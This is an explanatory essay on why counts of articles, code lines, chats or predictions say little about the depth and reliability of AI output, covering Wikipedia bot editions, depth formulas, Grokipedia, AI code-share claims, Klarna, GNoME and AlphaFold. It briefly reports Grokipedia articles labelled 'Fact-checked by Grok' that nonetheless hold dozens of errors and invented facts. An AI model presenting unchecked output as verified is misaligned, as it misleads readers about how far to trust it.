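# Coverage versus depth metrics in judging AI systems that replace human knowledge work

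## Article counts, coverage and depth: the terms and an early example

People who claim that an AI system has matched or replaced a human institution often support the claim with a count, such as the number of articles published, tasks completed, customer chats handled or lines of code written. A count can roughly indicate coverage, meaning how much of a field the output reaches, but it gives little information about depth, meaning how good and dependable the output is. The gap between coverage and depth is older than today's AI systems, and one of the largest examples is in Wikipedia, the online encyclopedia that volunteers write in more than 300 languages.

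The Cebuano Wikipedia is the second-largest edition by number of articles. Cebuano is the language of about 20 million people, mostly in the southern Philippines. In late 2026 its edition held about 6.1 million articles, compared with 7.3 million in English and 3.2 million in German. Bots, programs that edit the site automatically, had created nearly all of the Cebuano articles. The edition had 245 active users, meaning registered users who had made at least one edit in the past thirty days. That is one active user for every 25,000 articles, compared with one for every 29 in the English edition.

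### How Lsjbot wrote the articles

Lsjbot, a program written by the Swedish linguist Sverker Johansson, created most of the articles. Wilson (2020), in *The World's Second Largest Wikipedia Is Written Almost Entirely by One Bot*, reported a Wikipedia administrator's tally in which Lsjbot had created 5,331,028 of the edition's 5,378,570 articles, or 99.1 percent.

Lsjbot fills sentence templates with data and is not a language model. Johansson told Wilson that he first picked a subject, such as the parts of the body, and looked for machine-readable databases that covered it. For places he used GeoNames, a database of geographical names. He then wrote reusable sentences with gaps, and the bot filled the gaps from the database, added a panel of facts, categories and links to other articles, and saved the page. *Wikipedia's largest non-English version was created by a bot* (Phiddian, 2025) gives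 the example "The X is a Y that belongs to the Z family", which the bot fills with lion, mammal and cat. A few hundred such templates were enough for a couple of million articles on plants and animals and another four million on geography. Johansson is not fluent in Cebuano, but he chose it because it is his wife's native language, and she helped him write the templates.

Volunteers on the Philippine editions found grammatical errors in many of the pages, and sometimes factual ones, which Phiddian attributes to imperfect translation. A mistake in a template recurs in every article that uses it. The edition had too few editors to repair pages nearly as fast as the bot had made them. In 2018 someone proposed deleting the whole edition, including the human-written articles, but the proposal failed. A small group has since tried to improve the pages, partly with Johansson's help, but one Philippine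 volunteer told Phiddian that the work was more than volunteers alone could do.

Wilson's evidence on individual articles is more favourable. Another administrator drew a random sample of 1,000 Lsjbot articles, and most of those that Wilson's outlet reviewed were "surprisingly well constructed". Josh Lim, who edits other Philippine editions and has criticised the flood of bot articles, also told Phiddian that the underlying facts were true whatever one thought of the translations. That depends on the databases being accurate. Commenting on The ed17's 2014 news report, *Bot-created Wikipedia articles covered in the Wall Street Journal*, an editor called Kaldari objected that species bots typically draw on non-specialist lists of every species anyone has ever described, including those that biologists no longer accept. Even a well-constructed article may therefore describe an invalid species.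 Kaldari added that nobody maintains the articles afterwards and that other editions copy them.

Johansson had hoped that a large stock of articles would attract a critical mass of readers and editors. It did not, and this was one of his reasons for retiring the bot, which has been largely inactive since 2021. Phiddian reports that in the Philippines the edition gets tens of thousands of page views a month, against more than 100 million for English Wikipedia. Lim blames the colonial devaluing of native languages for much of that difference, and he is probably right that bad articles are not the only cause. But the edition in Tagalog, another Philippine language, gets about 2 million local views a month with less than one percent as many articles.

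### What the count contains and what it leaves out

The figure of 6.1 million is an *output count*, a number of things produced, such as articles, tasks, chats, papers or lines of code. A page can count as an article with very little content. In Wikipedia's early years, according to The Signpost (2015), the site's volunteer-run newspaper, a page counted if it was in the main section of the site, was not a redirect and contained at least one comma. The comma rule kept out very short pages in English, but it worked badly for languages that use commas differently or have none. In March 2003 editors voted to require a link to another page of the wiki instead. A program can apply either test without anyone reading the page, and a filled-in template passes both.

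*Coverage* is the share of the subjects or tasks in a field for which a system has produced something. Unlike an output count, it needs a denominator, and the choice of denominator greatly affects the result. In mid-2015 about 96 percent of the Cebuano articles were on living things and another 3 percent on towns and communities, so coverage would look high against a catalogue of species and low against a list of what people in Cebu might want to look up. An earlier bot had done even worse by the second measure, filling the young edition with thousands of articles on French communes while there were still few on subjects of local interest.

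*Depth* is how good and dependable the output is. Four parts of it are missing from any output count.

Article counts don't reflect the severity of errors. An article that is wrong about which mushrooms are safe to eat could kill someone, but it adds one to the total, just like a beetle article whose only fault is a clumsy verb. Counts also leave out *maintenance*, the work of reviewing, correcting and updating output after a system has produced it. Rivers rarely change course, but species get reclassified and towns merge, so an article that was right when the bot saved it can become wrong without being edited.

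*Provenance* is the record of where a statement came from and who or what changed it. Lsjbot's statements are fairly easy to trace. As Johansson points out, the bot only puts existing information into existing sentences, so an error can come only from a database entry or a template. He told Phiddian that the output of language models is, by contrast, "fiction". That is too sweeping for current systems, which can look up sources and cite them. But a language model still composes new sentences, which need not match any single record that a checker could inspect.

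The last is quality in the *long tail*, the many items that are each rarely read or requested. Almost all of the Cebuano edition is in the long tail. Readers eventually notice and fix mistakes on popular pages, but nobody may ever fix one on a page about a minor stream.

A *parity claim* says that an AI system does the work of a human institution at least as well, and the *human comparator* is the institution, team or professional the system is compared with. People now make such claims about far more capable systems than Lsjbot, including Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia, but Lsjbot is enough to show the difficulty of judging them by output counts. The Cebuano Wikipedia has nearly twice as many articles as the German one, yet few people who know both would call it the better encyclopedia.

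Part of the reason is that a human institution does more than produce output; for example, it chooses what to cover. The Tagalog edition of Wikipedia had grown to about 80,000 articles in what Lim calls a "race to the bottom" among Philippine editions. He and his colleagues have cut it by around half so that they can look after what is left. An output count would show only a loss of about 40,000 articles. Heather Ford, a researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, told Phiddian that decisions about what belongs in Wikipedia depend on labour as well as on how notable a subject is.

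An institution also corrects itself, keeps records and answers for its mistakes. Wilson writes that since 2006 a group of editors on the English Wikipedia has approved bots before they run, and that since 2010 the edition's policy has ruled out bot-written content in the vast majority of cases. The site logs every edit, so Wilson's outlet could check Johansson's account of Lsjbot's activity against the bot's edit log. The Swedish edition's editors at first agreed to the bot, and when they changed their minds, they could take it up with Johansson, who was known to run it.

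Human reference works sometimes pad too. The ed17 relates that a German editor answered questions about bot articles by pointing to "Aguaxima", an entry that Denis Diderot wrote for the eighteenth-century French *Encyclopédie*. Diderot knew only that the aguaxima was a plant in Brazil. He wrote the entry for readers who would rather find something stupid than nothing, and complained in it about how little he had to go on. The entry still counts as one article, but readers can at least tell from his complaint how far to trust it.

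### The Wikipedia depth formula

Wikipedia's community saw early on that article counts could mislead. In 2006 Wikimedia, the foundation behind the site, began to publish a companion figure called depth. The *Wikipedia depth formula* is a ratio of edits and non-article pages to articles, and it measures editing activity rather than depth as defined above.

Alshahrani, Alshahrani and Matthews (2023), in *DEPTH+*, trace how it grew. The 2006 version was simply edits divided by articles. If someone pastes in a page and nobody touches it again, it has one edit, while a page that many people have worked on may have hundreds. Wikimedia then multiplied this by the ratio of non-articles to articles. Non-articles are everything else on the wiki: discussion pages, user pages, project pages, templates, images, categories and redirects. The thought was that a real community leaves a lot of these behind.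 A third factor followed in 2007, giving

Wikipedia depth = (edits ÷ articles) × (non-articles ÷ articles) × (1 − stub ratio)

where the stub ratio is articles divided by all pages. Despite the name, it has nothing to do with how short the articles are. It lowers the score of an edition that consists mostly of articles with little around them.

The statistics for mid-2026 in Meta-Wiki's *List of Wikipedias*, a table that Wikimedia's volunteers maintain, give the following for the two largest editions.

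| | English | Cebuano |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 7,217,911 | 6,115,368 |
| All pages | 66,002,220 | 11,235,042 |
| Non-articles (all pages minus articles) | 58,784,309 | 5,119,674 |
| Edits | 1,362,609,223 | 37,002,297 |
| Edits ÷ articles | 188.8 | 6.05 |
| Non-articles ÷ articles | 8.14 | 0.84 |
| 1 − stub ratio | 0.891 | 0.456 |
| Wikipedia depth | 1,369 | 2.3 |

The Cebuano edition has 85 percent as many articles as the English one, but the English edition's depth score is almost 600 times as high. The formula is therefore useful as a rough way to flag mass-produced editions, and The ed17 used it that way in 2014. Among five large editions that had relied heavily on bots, the highest score was 18, compared with 90 for the German edition.

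It fails as a measure of quality, and a little algebra helps to show why. Since all pages are either articles or non-articles, 1 minus the stub ratio is the same as non-articles divided by all pages. Put that in and rearrange, and the formula becomes

Wikipedia depth = (edits ÷ all pages) × (non-articles ÷ articles)²

The formula squares the ratio of non-articles to articles, so the pages that most affect the score are ones that readers of the encyclopedia hardly ever open.

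The Vietnamese edition's score fell by six-sevenths because the number of pages that are not articles fell. In the 2023 figures that Alshahrani and colleagues collected, the edition had 1.28 million articles and 18.1 million other pages, and it scored 719. By mid-2026, on Meta-Wiki's figures, it had slightly more articles and 5.5 million more edits, but only 3.3 million other pages, and it scored 104. Deleting articles can raise the score sharply. The edition in Volapük, a nineteenth-century constructed language, gained more than 100,000 bot articles in 2007. When editors removed most of them, its score rose from 15 in July 2022 to 277 in January 2023. The deletion may well have been wise, but the score could rise this much without any improvement to the remaining articles.

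Edit counts are also a poor input, because the formula treats all edits alike. A careful correction, an act of vandalism and the edit that undoes it each add one. Alshahrani and colleagues give the example of July 2022, when editors of the English Wikipedia fought over the definition of "recession" until the site restricted who could change the page. Every reversal in that fight raised the score slightly. Bots can inflate the score further. In the Serbo-Croatian edition, bots had made more than 41 percent of the edits on articles and created more than 55 percent of the articles, yet that edition scores 750 on Meta-Wiki's table while German scores 93. Very small editions can score even higher. The Cree Wikipedia, with 161 articles, had a computed value of 2,769 in 2023, more than twice the English figure. Wikipedia's published list printed dashes instead of the number in such cases.

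All of these figures can be calculated without reading an article. The Cebuano edition would still score 2.3 if it placed every river in the wrong country. Meta-Wiki's note on the column describes depth as a rough indicator of collaborative quality and adds that it "does not refer to academic quality".

### What DEPTH+ changes

Alshahrani and colleagues wanted a better measure because developers train language models on Wikipedia's text, and an edition full of bot articles may represent its language and speakers badly. Their replacement, DEPTH+, first subtracts bot-created articles and bot-made edits from the totals. For the Cebuano edition in March 2023, this removed 6,099,406 of 6,123,587 articles and 94 percent of the edits on them.

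Subtraction alone makes the old formula worse. Take away the bot articles and about 24,000 are left in the denominator, while the millions of non-article pages stay in the numerator and the formula squares the result. Alshahrani and colleagues tried it and found that Cebuano and several other bot-heavy editions came out with implausibly high values. So they also dropped the squaring and brought in the people:

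DEPTH+ = editors × (edits ÷ all pages) × (non-articles ÷ articles)

Here "editors" means the number of administrators multiplied by the share of registered users who are active. On the mid-2026 figures this term is about 3.8 for English and less than 0.01 for Cebuano, which accounts for much of the difference between their scores. In the 2023 results English scored 377, Vietnamese 3.9, Serbo-Croatian 0.99 and Cree 0.37. German, French, Italian and Japanese came next after English, and no scores had to be replaced with dashes.

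That ranking is weaker evidence than it seems, because Alshahrani and colleagues included the number of administrators to give large editions priority, then counted it as a success that large editions came out on top. They did not check the scores against the accuracy of any articles. They hypothesize that more human collaboration makes an edition more faithful to its language, but leave testing this for later work.

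Alshahrani and colleagues themselves name two other weaknesses. The count of active users covers only the past thirty days, so a quiet month lowers an edition's score even if its articles have not changed. Subtracting bots also does not catch mass production by an ordinary account. In earlier work on the Egyptian Arabic edition, Alshahrani and other colleagues found that one registered user had produced more than a million articles by shallow translation from English. No central statistic separates such pages from the rest, and Alshahrani and colleagues see no way to count them except by examining each edition individually.

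## Why output counts are cited as proof of parity

Few people have argued that the Cebuano Wikipedia is as good as the English one, despite its high article count. Claims that current AI systems match human workers are easier to believe because these systems write fluent articles and working programs. The systems' makers often support such claims with similar counts of output.

### Grokipedia's articles

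Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its language model Grok, on October 27, 2025. The next day, the site's landing page listed 885,279 articles (Michigan Public, 2025). *Elon Musk's 'Grokipedia' cites Wikipedia as a source* (Paoli, 2025) compared that figure with the English Wikipedia's 7 million and quoted Musk's opinion that even version 0.1 was better than Wikipedia.

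*Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia* (Tuquero, 2025) reports that Musk also promised Grokipedia would "exceed Wikipedia by several orders of magnitude in breadth, depth and accuracy". An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the promise about breadth, read literally, would require billions of articles. Depth and accuracy have no obvious unit. A thousandfold gain in accuracy would presumably mean a thousandth of the errors, and checking that would first require finding and counting Wikipedia's errors.

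Musk went on to publicise the article count. On December 30 he posted that Grokipedia "is growing" and gave a total of 1,795,736 articles. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Grokipedia 'Is Growing' After Surging to 1.8M Articles* followed the news with a section on whether the site could overtake Wikipedia by 2027. By August 2026 the landing page gave a count of more than 6 million, according to *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026). That is almost seven times the launch figure and not far short of the English Wikipedia's total.

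The total includes many articles that Grok largely copied from Wikipedia, and DiResta and Robertson found that millions of minor pages had no recorded visits. It also includes two articles about the journalist Bill Adair, who describes both in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (2026). One merges him with a baseball player of the same name, who died in 2002, and credits him with 19 years in the minor leagues. The other is about 5,600 words long, and he found 32 errors in it. Wikipedia's article on him has 700 words and, he says, no errors. These two articles can't establish an error rate for the site, but judging depth by length would rank the 5,600-word article far above Wikipedia's.

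### The share of code that AI writes

Software companies usually give a percentage instead of a total. In April 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated 75 percent of the company's new code. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) gives earlier figures of 25 percent in 2024 and 50 percent in autumn 2025. Human developers review the code after AI generates it, which The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* mentions but many headlines omit.

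Anthropic, which makes Claude, published a similar figure in *When AI builds itself*. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, Nolan (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding tool, had written no code himself for more than two months.

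OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put the share of the company's code written by AI at roughly 80 percent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026). But JBizNews' *OpenAI’s Greg Brockman Says AI Went From Writing 20% To 80%* quotes him as saying that the tools went from writing 20 percent of "your code" to 80 percent, which could describe programmers in general. OpenAI has also published a clearer case, Lopopolo's *Harness engineering* (2026), which describes a team that built a product with "0 lines of manually-written code" in what the team estimates was a tenth of the usual time. After five months the product had more than a million lines of code, according to *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on programmer Martin Fowler's website.

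These percentages don't all measure the same thing. As The Next Web points out, 80 percent could be the share of lines that AI wrote or the share of coding work in which it played any part, perhaps just completing a line. A percentage may also hold for some teams but not for the whole company. In September 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90 percent" of the code (quoted in Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026, *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*). Asked later whether 90 percent held for all of Anthropic's code, he said that it held on many teams, though not uniformly. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that the figure was about right for a minority of teams and that the company-wide average was more like 50 percent.

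Even an exact share of AI-written code would not measure how much human work the AI had replaced. A programmer who dictated every line to a weak model could truthfully report 100 percent and save no time. Companies may act on the figure anyway. Semafor relays a report that Snap, which makes Snapchat, reached 65 percent in April 2026 and immediately cut its planned headcount.

### Chats and crystals converted into human work

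Some companies also convert the count into an amount of human labour. In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant, built with OpenAI, had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month. That was two-thirds of the company's customer service chats and, Klarna said, equivalent to the work of 700 full-time agents.

Klarna's announcement gave no formula for the figure of 700 agents. Dividing 2.3 million chats by 700 agents gives about 3,300 chats each per month, or about 155 per working day. Klarna also said that customers' problems had previously taken 11 minutes to resolve, and at that pace 155 chats would take more than 28 hours. Presumably human agents handled several chats at once, or Klarna counted many of the assistant's chats as easier than a typical human one. The two explanations have different implications for replacing human agents.

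Klarna did report some evidence of quality. Customer satisfaction was on a par with that of human agents, and repeat inquiries had fallen by 25 percent. But both figures are averages, and an average over millions of simple questions can hide poor handling of a few thousand difficult ones. In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost, which lowered quality. Klarna began to recruit people again so that customers could always reach a human. Even as it hired, its estimate of the assistant's work kept rising, reaching the equivalent of 853 agents by late 2025.

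In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that GNoME, a system that predicts which crystal structures are stable, had found 2.2 million new crystals, which it described as "nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge". DeepMind appears to have based this figure on the output of earlier computational projects, which it credited with about 28,000 new materials over the previous decade. At that rate of 2,800 a year, finding 2.2 million would take 786 years.

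The conversion treats every predicted crystal as worth the same as one from the earlier work, but the accompanying paper gives reasons to doubt this. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) called a crystal stable if calculations showed that it would not break down into a mixture of other compounds with lower energy. The 2.2 million crystals passed that test against previously known compounds, and about 381,000 still passed when the researchers also compared the new crystals with one another. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures.

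Two materials scientists, Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, then examined the list of stable candidates. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024) they reported "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once novel, credible and useful. Many candidates contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use. Others were small variations on known compounds, or had neatly ordered atoms that would probably be disordered in a real sample. They also objected to the word "materials", which in their field implies that a compound has some demonstrated use. DeepMind stood by its paper. Cheetham and Seshadri accepted that such methods could be valuable, and the 736 matches are evidence that the predictions can be right. But the dispute is over how much chemists gained, and "800 years" is an estimate of that gain made before anyone had examined the compounds.

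### Why counts are convincing

The simplest reason is that counting is fast. A program can count 6 million articles in moments, while a person who spent ten minutes checking each one would need a million hours, or about 500 working years. Counts are also easy to compare, because AI and human output are counted in the same unit and Wikipedia has published its article totals since its early years.

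Managers are also tempted to rely on output counts. Luo and Guo (2026), in *AI-Era Software Developer Productivity and Performance Metrics*, surveyed practitioners in February 2026 and found widespread reliance on volume measures that are easy to collect. Respondents had only moderate confidence that their current metrics reflected performance once developers were using AI. *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding* argues that companies report adoption rates because adoption is easier to measure than benefit. In its example of how line counts can mislead, a developer improves a program by replacing 2,000 tangled lines with 200 clean ones, but the change counts as a loss of 1,800 lines.

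Volume also used to be a fairly good sign of quality, because the cost of each article screened out worthless subjects and careless publishers. If an encyclopedia article takes 200 dollars' worth of an expert's time, a publisher will commission it only if someone is likely to want it, and a publisher that can afford 100,000 such articles can probably afford editors too. If the cost falls to a few cents, almost any subject is worth publishing, and a large total no longer implies that anybody chose the subjects or read the results. This screening was never perfect. Koren and colleagues report that only 10.3 million of about 125 million projects on the code-sharing site GitHub had ever received a star, which users give to projects they like.

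Research papers provide some evidence that output rises when people start using language models. In *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Science, 2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues studied about 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, from 2018 to mid-2024. They trained a detector to recognise abstracts that a language model had probably helped to write, then compared each author's output before and after the first detected use with that of similar authors who showed no such signs. After adoption, output rose by about 36 percent on arXiv, which is mostly physics, mathematics and computer science, by 53 percent on the biology site bioRxiv, and by 60 percent on the social science site SSRN.

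The study also tested whether polished prose was still a sign of good work. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference among papers that showed no sign of language model use, but with a lower chance among papers that did. Good prose used to take authors a lot of effort, so reviewers could treat it as a rough sign of care, but with a language model it takes almost none.

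The study's detector may miss authors who rewrite a model's text, and the study may overestimate the effect on output if people turn to a language model just when they have several papers to finish. The models also date from mid-2024 or earlier, so newer ones may well add more to the content of a paper. Some of the extra output is a real benefit, because the increases were largest among authors likely to be non-native speakers of English, for whom writing had been a barrier unrelated to the quality of their research.

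The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick described another cause, *attribute substitution*, in *Representativeness Revisited* (2002). When people face a hard question, they often answer an easier, related one without noticing the switch. For example, someone asked whether one encyclopedia is as good as another might instead answer the easier question of which is bigger.

*The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1984) tested how the number and quality of arguments affect persuasion. Students received either three or nine arguments for a new compulsory exam, all strong or all weak. Students whom the exam would not affect were more persuaded by nine arguments than by three, even when all nine were weak. Students who expected to sit the exam paid attention to quality, and additional weak arguments did not persuade them. If this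 carries over to parity claims, a count will persuade casual readers more than people who depend on the output. This extrapolates from American undergraduates, but it fits the Klarna case, where the company had to deal with the difficult chats itself.

Companies that sell AI also benefit from large output counts. The Next Web reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in 2026 and was aiming for a stock market listing at up to $1 trillion, and says that claims about AI coding help justify such spending. Another Next Web article, on how OpenAI's staff use its coding agent, cautions that near-universal adoption inside the company selling a product is different from demand outside it. Staff can also be less impressed than their executives. 404 Media's *Google Employees Internally Share Memes About How Its AI Sucks* reported that some Google engineers complain that the AI is bad at coding and makes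 their jobs harder.

An interested party can still be right, and a company's code records are stronger evidence than memes. Critics have interests too, since Wikipedia's supporters and professional programmers both stand to lose if the claims are true. The more practical problem is that a company has many figures about its product and is likely to publicise the ones that look best, while few outsiders can see the rest.

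### What happens when the count becomes a target

Besides measuring output poorly, a count can make the output worse. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being reliable once people treat it as a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart was writing in the 1970s about attempts to control the money supply, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law this general form. *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding* applies it to programmers. If managers track the number of commits (the batches of changes that developers save), developers make more and smaller ones, which raises the count without improving the work.

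Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained the mechanism in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). Their model concerns someone who does several tasks for an employer who can measure only some of them. A simplified version needs two tasks. A producer puts effort *a* into making more articles and effort *b* into checking them. The buyer can count articles but can't see the checking, and so pays *s* per unit of *a* and nothing for *b*. The producer has some motive *m* of its own to check, such as pride or concern for its reputation. Effort is costly, and the two tasks compete for the same time and money, to a degree *k* between 0 and 1. The producer then chooses *a* and *b* to maximise

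s·a + m·b − ½a² − ½b² − k·a·b

The first two terms are what the producer gains and the other three are what the effort costs. Setting the derivatives with respect to *a* and *b* to zero gives s = a + k·b and m = b + k·a, and solving these two equations gives

a = (s − k·m) ÷ (1 − k²)

b = (m − k·s) ÷ (1 − k²)

The reward *s* has a minus sign in the second formula, so paying more for articles always reduces checking. The results for m = 1 and k = ½ are as follows.

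| Reward per article (s) | Effort on articles (a) | Effort on checking (b) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |

At a reward of 2, the producer stops checking, although it still cares about accuracy as much as before. Holmström and Milgrom discuss how teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect whatever the tests leave out. They conclude that a fixed wage can work better than a strong reward for measurable tasks when another important task can't be measured.

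The result depends on *k*, which is zero if the tasks don't compete at all. In that case, a reward for articles doesn't affect the checking. AI may lower *k* because it can both produce and check work. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer now reads proposed code changes before they merge. In a retrospective test, the company found that reviewing every change this way would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai site. Anthropic also says that it doesn't reward staff for lines of code, which removes the most direct incentive to pad. But even with AI, checking takes some money and attention, and a company has less reason to pay for it if its customers and investors ask only about volume.

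### What counts are good for

Counts carry some information, because a missing article helps no one, and a mediocre article on an obscure subject may be better than nothing if readers know how far to trust it. Despite his complaints, Adair found that Grokipedia adds content and context that Wikipedia often lacks, and that AI is good at finding details in obscure parts of the internet. He says the concise Wikipedia article about him dwells on trivial events in his career and underplays larger ones.

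Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia and has become one of its critics, defends Grokipedia by comparing it to early Wikipedia. In *Grokipedia*, a first look at the site from the days after its launch, he writes that Wikipedia "was all about quantity over quality", although its founders were ambitious about both. Its early articles were rarely as good as the best professional ones, but together they covered far more. He counts Grokipedia's nearly 900,000 articles among its strengths. He gave the article about himself a C because it repeated itself, made many small errors and invented some facts, including that his family was only nominally religious. He still considered a C for version 0.1 a significant victory, given how much the site might improve in a year.

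Wikipedia is a weaker precedent than it looks. Its rough early articles attracted people who improved them, and those people did more than the initial volume to make it a good encyclopedia. The Cebuano edition had the volume but never attracted enough editors. Sanger seems to recognise this, since he writes that Grokipedia still needs to find incentives for the public to contribute feedback, as well as software that uses that feedback competently. He also thought Grokipedia was not clearly better than Wikipedia at the time.

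A count can also refute a claim of coverage, though it can't prove one. An encyclopedia with 885,279 articles can't have a separate article on each of 7 million subjects, however good the articles are. Counts also help track adoption and capacity over time. A rise from low single digits to more than 80 percent of merged code in about fifteen months is a large change in how a company works, even if nobody can say exactly how much more the company achieves.

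Anthropic is fairly careful to distinguish output from productivity. It calls lines of code an imperfect measure of "quantity over quality" and says that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much, and Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. It also gives one count together with a result, reporting that in April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. That estimate is uncertain, but the fall in errors was measured, and it would justify the work equally well if it had taken only 80 fixes to achieve.

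The AlphaFold database publishes a very large output count along with information about the quality of each prediction. AlphaFold is Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Since 2022 the database, which DeepMind runs with the European Bioinformatics Institute, has held more than 200 million predicted structures, covering nearly every protein scientists had catalogued. Each amino acid in a structure has a confidence score from 0 to 100. A score above 90 indicates high expected accuracy, and a score between 70 and 90 means the backbone of the chain is usually right. Below 50, the predicted shape is too unreliable to interpret, and the low score often means that this part of the protein has no fixed shape in nature.

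These scores let anyone distinguish dependable coverage from total coverage. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reported predicted structures for 98.5 percent of human proteins, but a confident prediction for only 58 percent of the amino acids and a very confident one for 36 percent. For the full database, the European Bioinformatics Institute rated about 35 percent of the predictions as highly accurate and another 45 percent as good enough for many purposes. Biologists should use the remaining structures, roughly 40 million, with great care, and they can see which ones those are. By contrast, Grokipedia's articles often carry the label "Fact-checked by Grok", including the one in which Adair found 32 errors.

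AlphaFold's confidence scores are themselves predictions, so they need testing too. DeepMind compared them with experimentally determined structures and found that they tracked accuracy well. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (Terwilliger et al., 2023) compared predictions directly with experimental data and found that many matched closely. Some parts did not match even where AlphaFold's confidence was very high, so the paper advises biologists to confirm by experiment any detail that a conclusion depends on.

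## Restating the claim: what was produced, accepted and used

Few systems that write articles or code publish confidence scores like AlphaFold's, so anyone judging a parity claim has to break down the headline count without them. The first step of an audit is to restate the claim as a series of smaller counts. The auditor starts with everything the system produced, then counts how many items are distinct, how many are new, how many a competent recipient would accept and how many people use. The auditor also has to specify which humans the system is being compared with, because "as good as a human" means little otherwise.

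In an invented example, a company publishes an AI-written reference work with 1,000,000 entries and says it has overtaken an established human-written work with 200,000. An auditor finds that 100,000 of the AI entries are duplicates, such as a second entry on the same town under an older name. The other 900,000 are distinct, but 200,000 of them adapt entries from the human work. According to the server logs, people have opened 500,000 of the distinct entries at least once.

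| Count | What it includes | AI work | Human work | AI work's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produced | The published total | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 5-fold |
| Distinct | Entries left after removing duplicates | 900,000 | 200,000 | 4.5-fold |
| New | Distinct entries that do not adapt the human work | 700,000 | 200,000 | 3.5-fold |
| Accepted | Entries good enough to use as delivered | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
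| Used | Distinct entries that someone has read | 500,000 | 200,000 | 2.5-fold |

The AI work's lead has fallen from fivefold to 2.5-fold, and no entry has yet been checked for correctness. The last row assumes that someone has read every entry in the human work, which the auditor should check too. If only 150,000 of those entries had been read, the AI work's lead would be 3.3-fold.

The number of entries that are both new and read depends on how many of the 200,000 adapted entries readers have opened. It is 300,000 if they have opened all of them and 500,000 if they have opened none. The lower end is more likely, since the editors of the human work presumably chose subjects that people look up.

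Whether to subtract the adapted entries depends on the claim. Someone who looks up a river doesn't care where the entry came from as long as it is right, so adapted entries count towards coverage. They are weaker evidence that the company has replaced the human work, because the company might struggle to keep them up to date if the human work closed.

### Choosing the human comparator

A claim that AI "matches human work" could mean the work of an average professional, the best professional or a whole institution, and the same output may meet one of these standards and fail another. The fairest comparison is usually with whatever the AI would replace. A firm that hires freelancers to translate its manuals can compare the AI with an average competent freelancer, since it would otherwise hire one. The best professional is the right comparison for a claim that AI exceeds all human ability, or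 for work that clients take to a leading specialist because an average one isn't good enough.

An institution is usually harder to match than most of its members. In the invented case, an average contributor to the human reference work may write a mediocre first draft, but editors reject some drafts and correct others before publication. If the company shows only that its AI's drafts beat an average contributor's, it hasn't shown that its reference work beats the edited one. Likewise, if a second model or a human editor checks each AI entry before publication, the auditor should judge the checked version.

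*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes skilled professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average. They don't know the project beforehand, so METR likens them to new hires or freelance contractors. Someone who already knew the code would probably be faster, so comparing an AI system with these professionals gives weaker evidence about whether it could replace experienced staff.

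Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested leading models on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave the models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they expect of a colleague. They dropped one task, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step.

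The human institution now uses AI as well, which complicates the comparison. If an auditor drops tasks once a model can do them, the score on the remaining tasks also understates how much of the original work AI can handle. The auditor should therefore state the date of the human comparator, say which AI tools its staff use, and keep solved tasks on the list.

### Distinct and new output

In real cases, even the number of items produced can be uncertain. *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* (Law, 2026) uses data from Ahrefs, which sells information about search traffic. By March 2026 its crawler, a program that follows links around the web, had found 737,930 Grokipedia pages, although Musk had announced about 1.8 million articles two months earlier. But the crawler had found only 3.7 million Wikipedia pages, about half the number of articles in the English edition alone. It evidently misses many pages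 on both sites, so its count doesn't show that Musk's was wrong.

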